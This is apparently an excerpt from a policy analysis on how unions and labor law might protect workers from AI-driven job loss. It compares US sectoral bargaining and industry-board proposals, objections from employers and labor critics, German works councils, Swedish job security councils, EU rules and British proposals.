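The PRO Act has been stuck for years. On December 3, 2026, Jody Calemine, the AFL-CIO's legislative director, defended it for more than two hours against Republican members of Congress and their witnesses, according to *AFL-CIO’s Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing* (Gruenberg, 2026), an article in the left-wing paper People's World.

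Unions in the United States usually negotiate with one employer at a time. Under sectoral bargaining, one agreement sets pay and conditions for a whole industry in an area, including companies whose own staff never voted for a union. Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, published in October, argues that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough to protect workers when technology changes. In modeling for the same think tank, the economist Jared Bernstein and others estimated that sectoral bargaining would raise the share of workers covered by an agreement from 11 percent to about 29 percent, or 42.4 million people, which would still leave about seven in ten without one.

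States can't simply introduce this themselves, because the National Labor Relations Act overrides state laws on bargaining in most of the private sector. In November the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposed that Congress lift that restriction for bargaining between workers and groups of employers over AI and related technology. This would be a much smaller change than rewriting labor law, but it would invite disputes over its limits, since a demand for minimum staffing could be about AI or just about workload.

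States and cities can now create industry boards, on which representatives of workers, employers and the government set minimum standards for an industry. This needs no change in federal law because setting a legal minimum is different from collective bargaining, according to the Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) at Harvard Law School. Six states and three cities have created such boards, according to the Center for American Progress's *4 things to know about sectoral bargaining*. Massachusetts and California have also begun sectoral bargaining for rideshare drivers, whom federal collective bargaining law doesn't cover. The two states' policies could lead to agreements for 900,000 people.

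A board could in principle require notice of new AI tools, or a fee on their use, in every call center in a state. Workers have a seat and a vote on the board, but its rules give them no power to refuse if the government's representatives side with employers.

### Objections to bargaining by industry

Employers' lawyers object that boards bypass the system Congress created. *Politics, Preemption, and Minimum Labor Standards* (2026), a law review article, treats sectoral wages and industry councils as part of a union-led erosion of the National Labor Relations Act. Under the Act, workers at each company choose whether to have a union, and the two sides then settle terms privately. Wages set through politics apply to people who never made that choice. A supporter could answer that few workers in exposed occupations have ever had a practical chance to make that choice.

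Dowrick and Spencer's model predicts that industry-wide and craft unions will resist new technology most, and sectoral bargaining would create more industry-wide unions. That might slow the spread of AI in the United States while foreign competitors went ahead, and consumers would pay more in the meantime. The prediction would be weaker for a sectoral agreement that settled pay and the technology together.

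The measured job effects also give opponents a reason to wait. Changing the law for 42 million workers is a large step when Fairlie and Wu could not detect job losses among recent graduates. But new bargaining institutions take years to build, and if lawmakers wait until the losses are obvious, workers will have lost most of the time in which their consent gave them leverage.

Some of the strongest criticism comes from the labor movement. The Nation's *How Workers Can Achieve Real Power* asks what happens when the two sides can't agree, what a hostile administration would do with the system, and how to keep a national minimum from becoming the most anyone gets. It proposes making workplaces easier to organize, then building industry-wide agreements from them. The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Offer of Sectoral Bargaining Is a Trick* adds that German and Swedish workers won their standards through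 decades of struggle, and that employers are now eroding them despite sectoral bargaining.

If the terms of an agreement depend on what workers could do without it, extending it to a call center where nobody would strike may produce weak terms. The rail clerks' experience is some evidence against this, because national bargaining covered many people who could not have stopped a train alone.

### What European workers already have

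German workers can slow down an AI tool without winning a strike. Sector-wide unions negotiate most pay, while elected works councils handle changes inside each company. The law gives a council a say over any technical system that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. Courts interpret this broadly, so office AI that logs what people type into it will usually qualify. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board decides, so the council can delay the tool and influence its terms but usually can't ban it. Since 2021, it has also been easier for councils to bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense.

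When a major change could substantially harm staff, a German works council can demand a "social plan" with severance or retraining, and the conciliation board can impose one. These legal rights come close to meeting the second and fourth premises. The evidence on robots was also encouraging, since plants with councils kept more of their existing workers and still adopted robots. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses the telephone company Deutsche Telekom as its case study and argues that such rights push employers toward AI that adds to workers' skills.

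One case at a large former state monopoly can't show how AI will affect a small firm without a works council. The robot study followed people who already had jobs. If a council protects these workers with a social plan, the employer may have more reason to save money by hiring fewer apprentices.

Sweden does more for people after they lose their jobs. Under its sectoral agreements, employers pay a small share of their payroll into job security councils, which advise dismissed workers and help them retrain. Nobody has to prove that a machine caused a dismissal, so the councils avoid the argument that makes bans on AI layoffs hard to enforce. Employers also pay before anyone knows which jobs will go, which spreads the cost across companies whether or not they automate. New graduates who never get a first job mostly fall outside this system as well.

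European Union law also regulates how managers use AI. Data protection law already limits automated decisions about workers, and newer rules address them directly, as a Swedish union lawyer explains in OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026). These rules apply when software helps to hire, assess or direct people, so they do not cover a company's decision to replace its whole translation department with AI.

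Britain has no German-style works councils and little sectoral bargaining in private companies. The think tank IPPR wants ministers to make employers disclose their use of AI and consult their workforce, or even negotiate, before introducing it. It also wants workers on company boards. Consultation alone would leave British workers in about the same position as an American union that has only effects bargaining.
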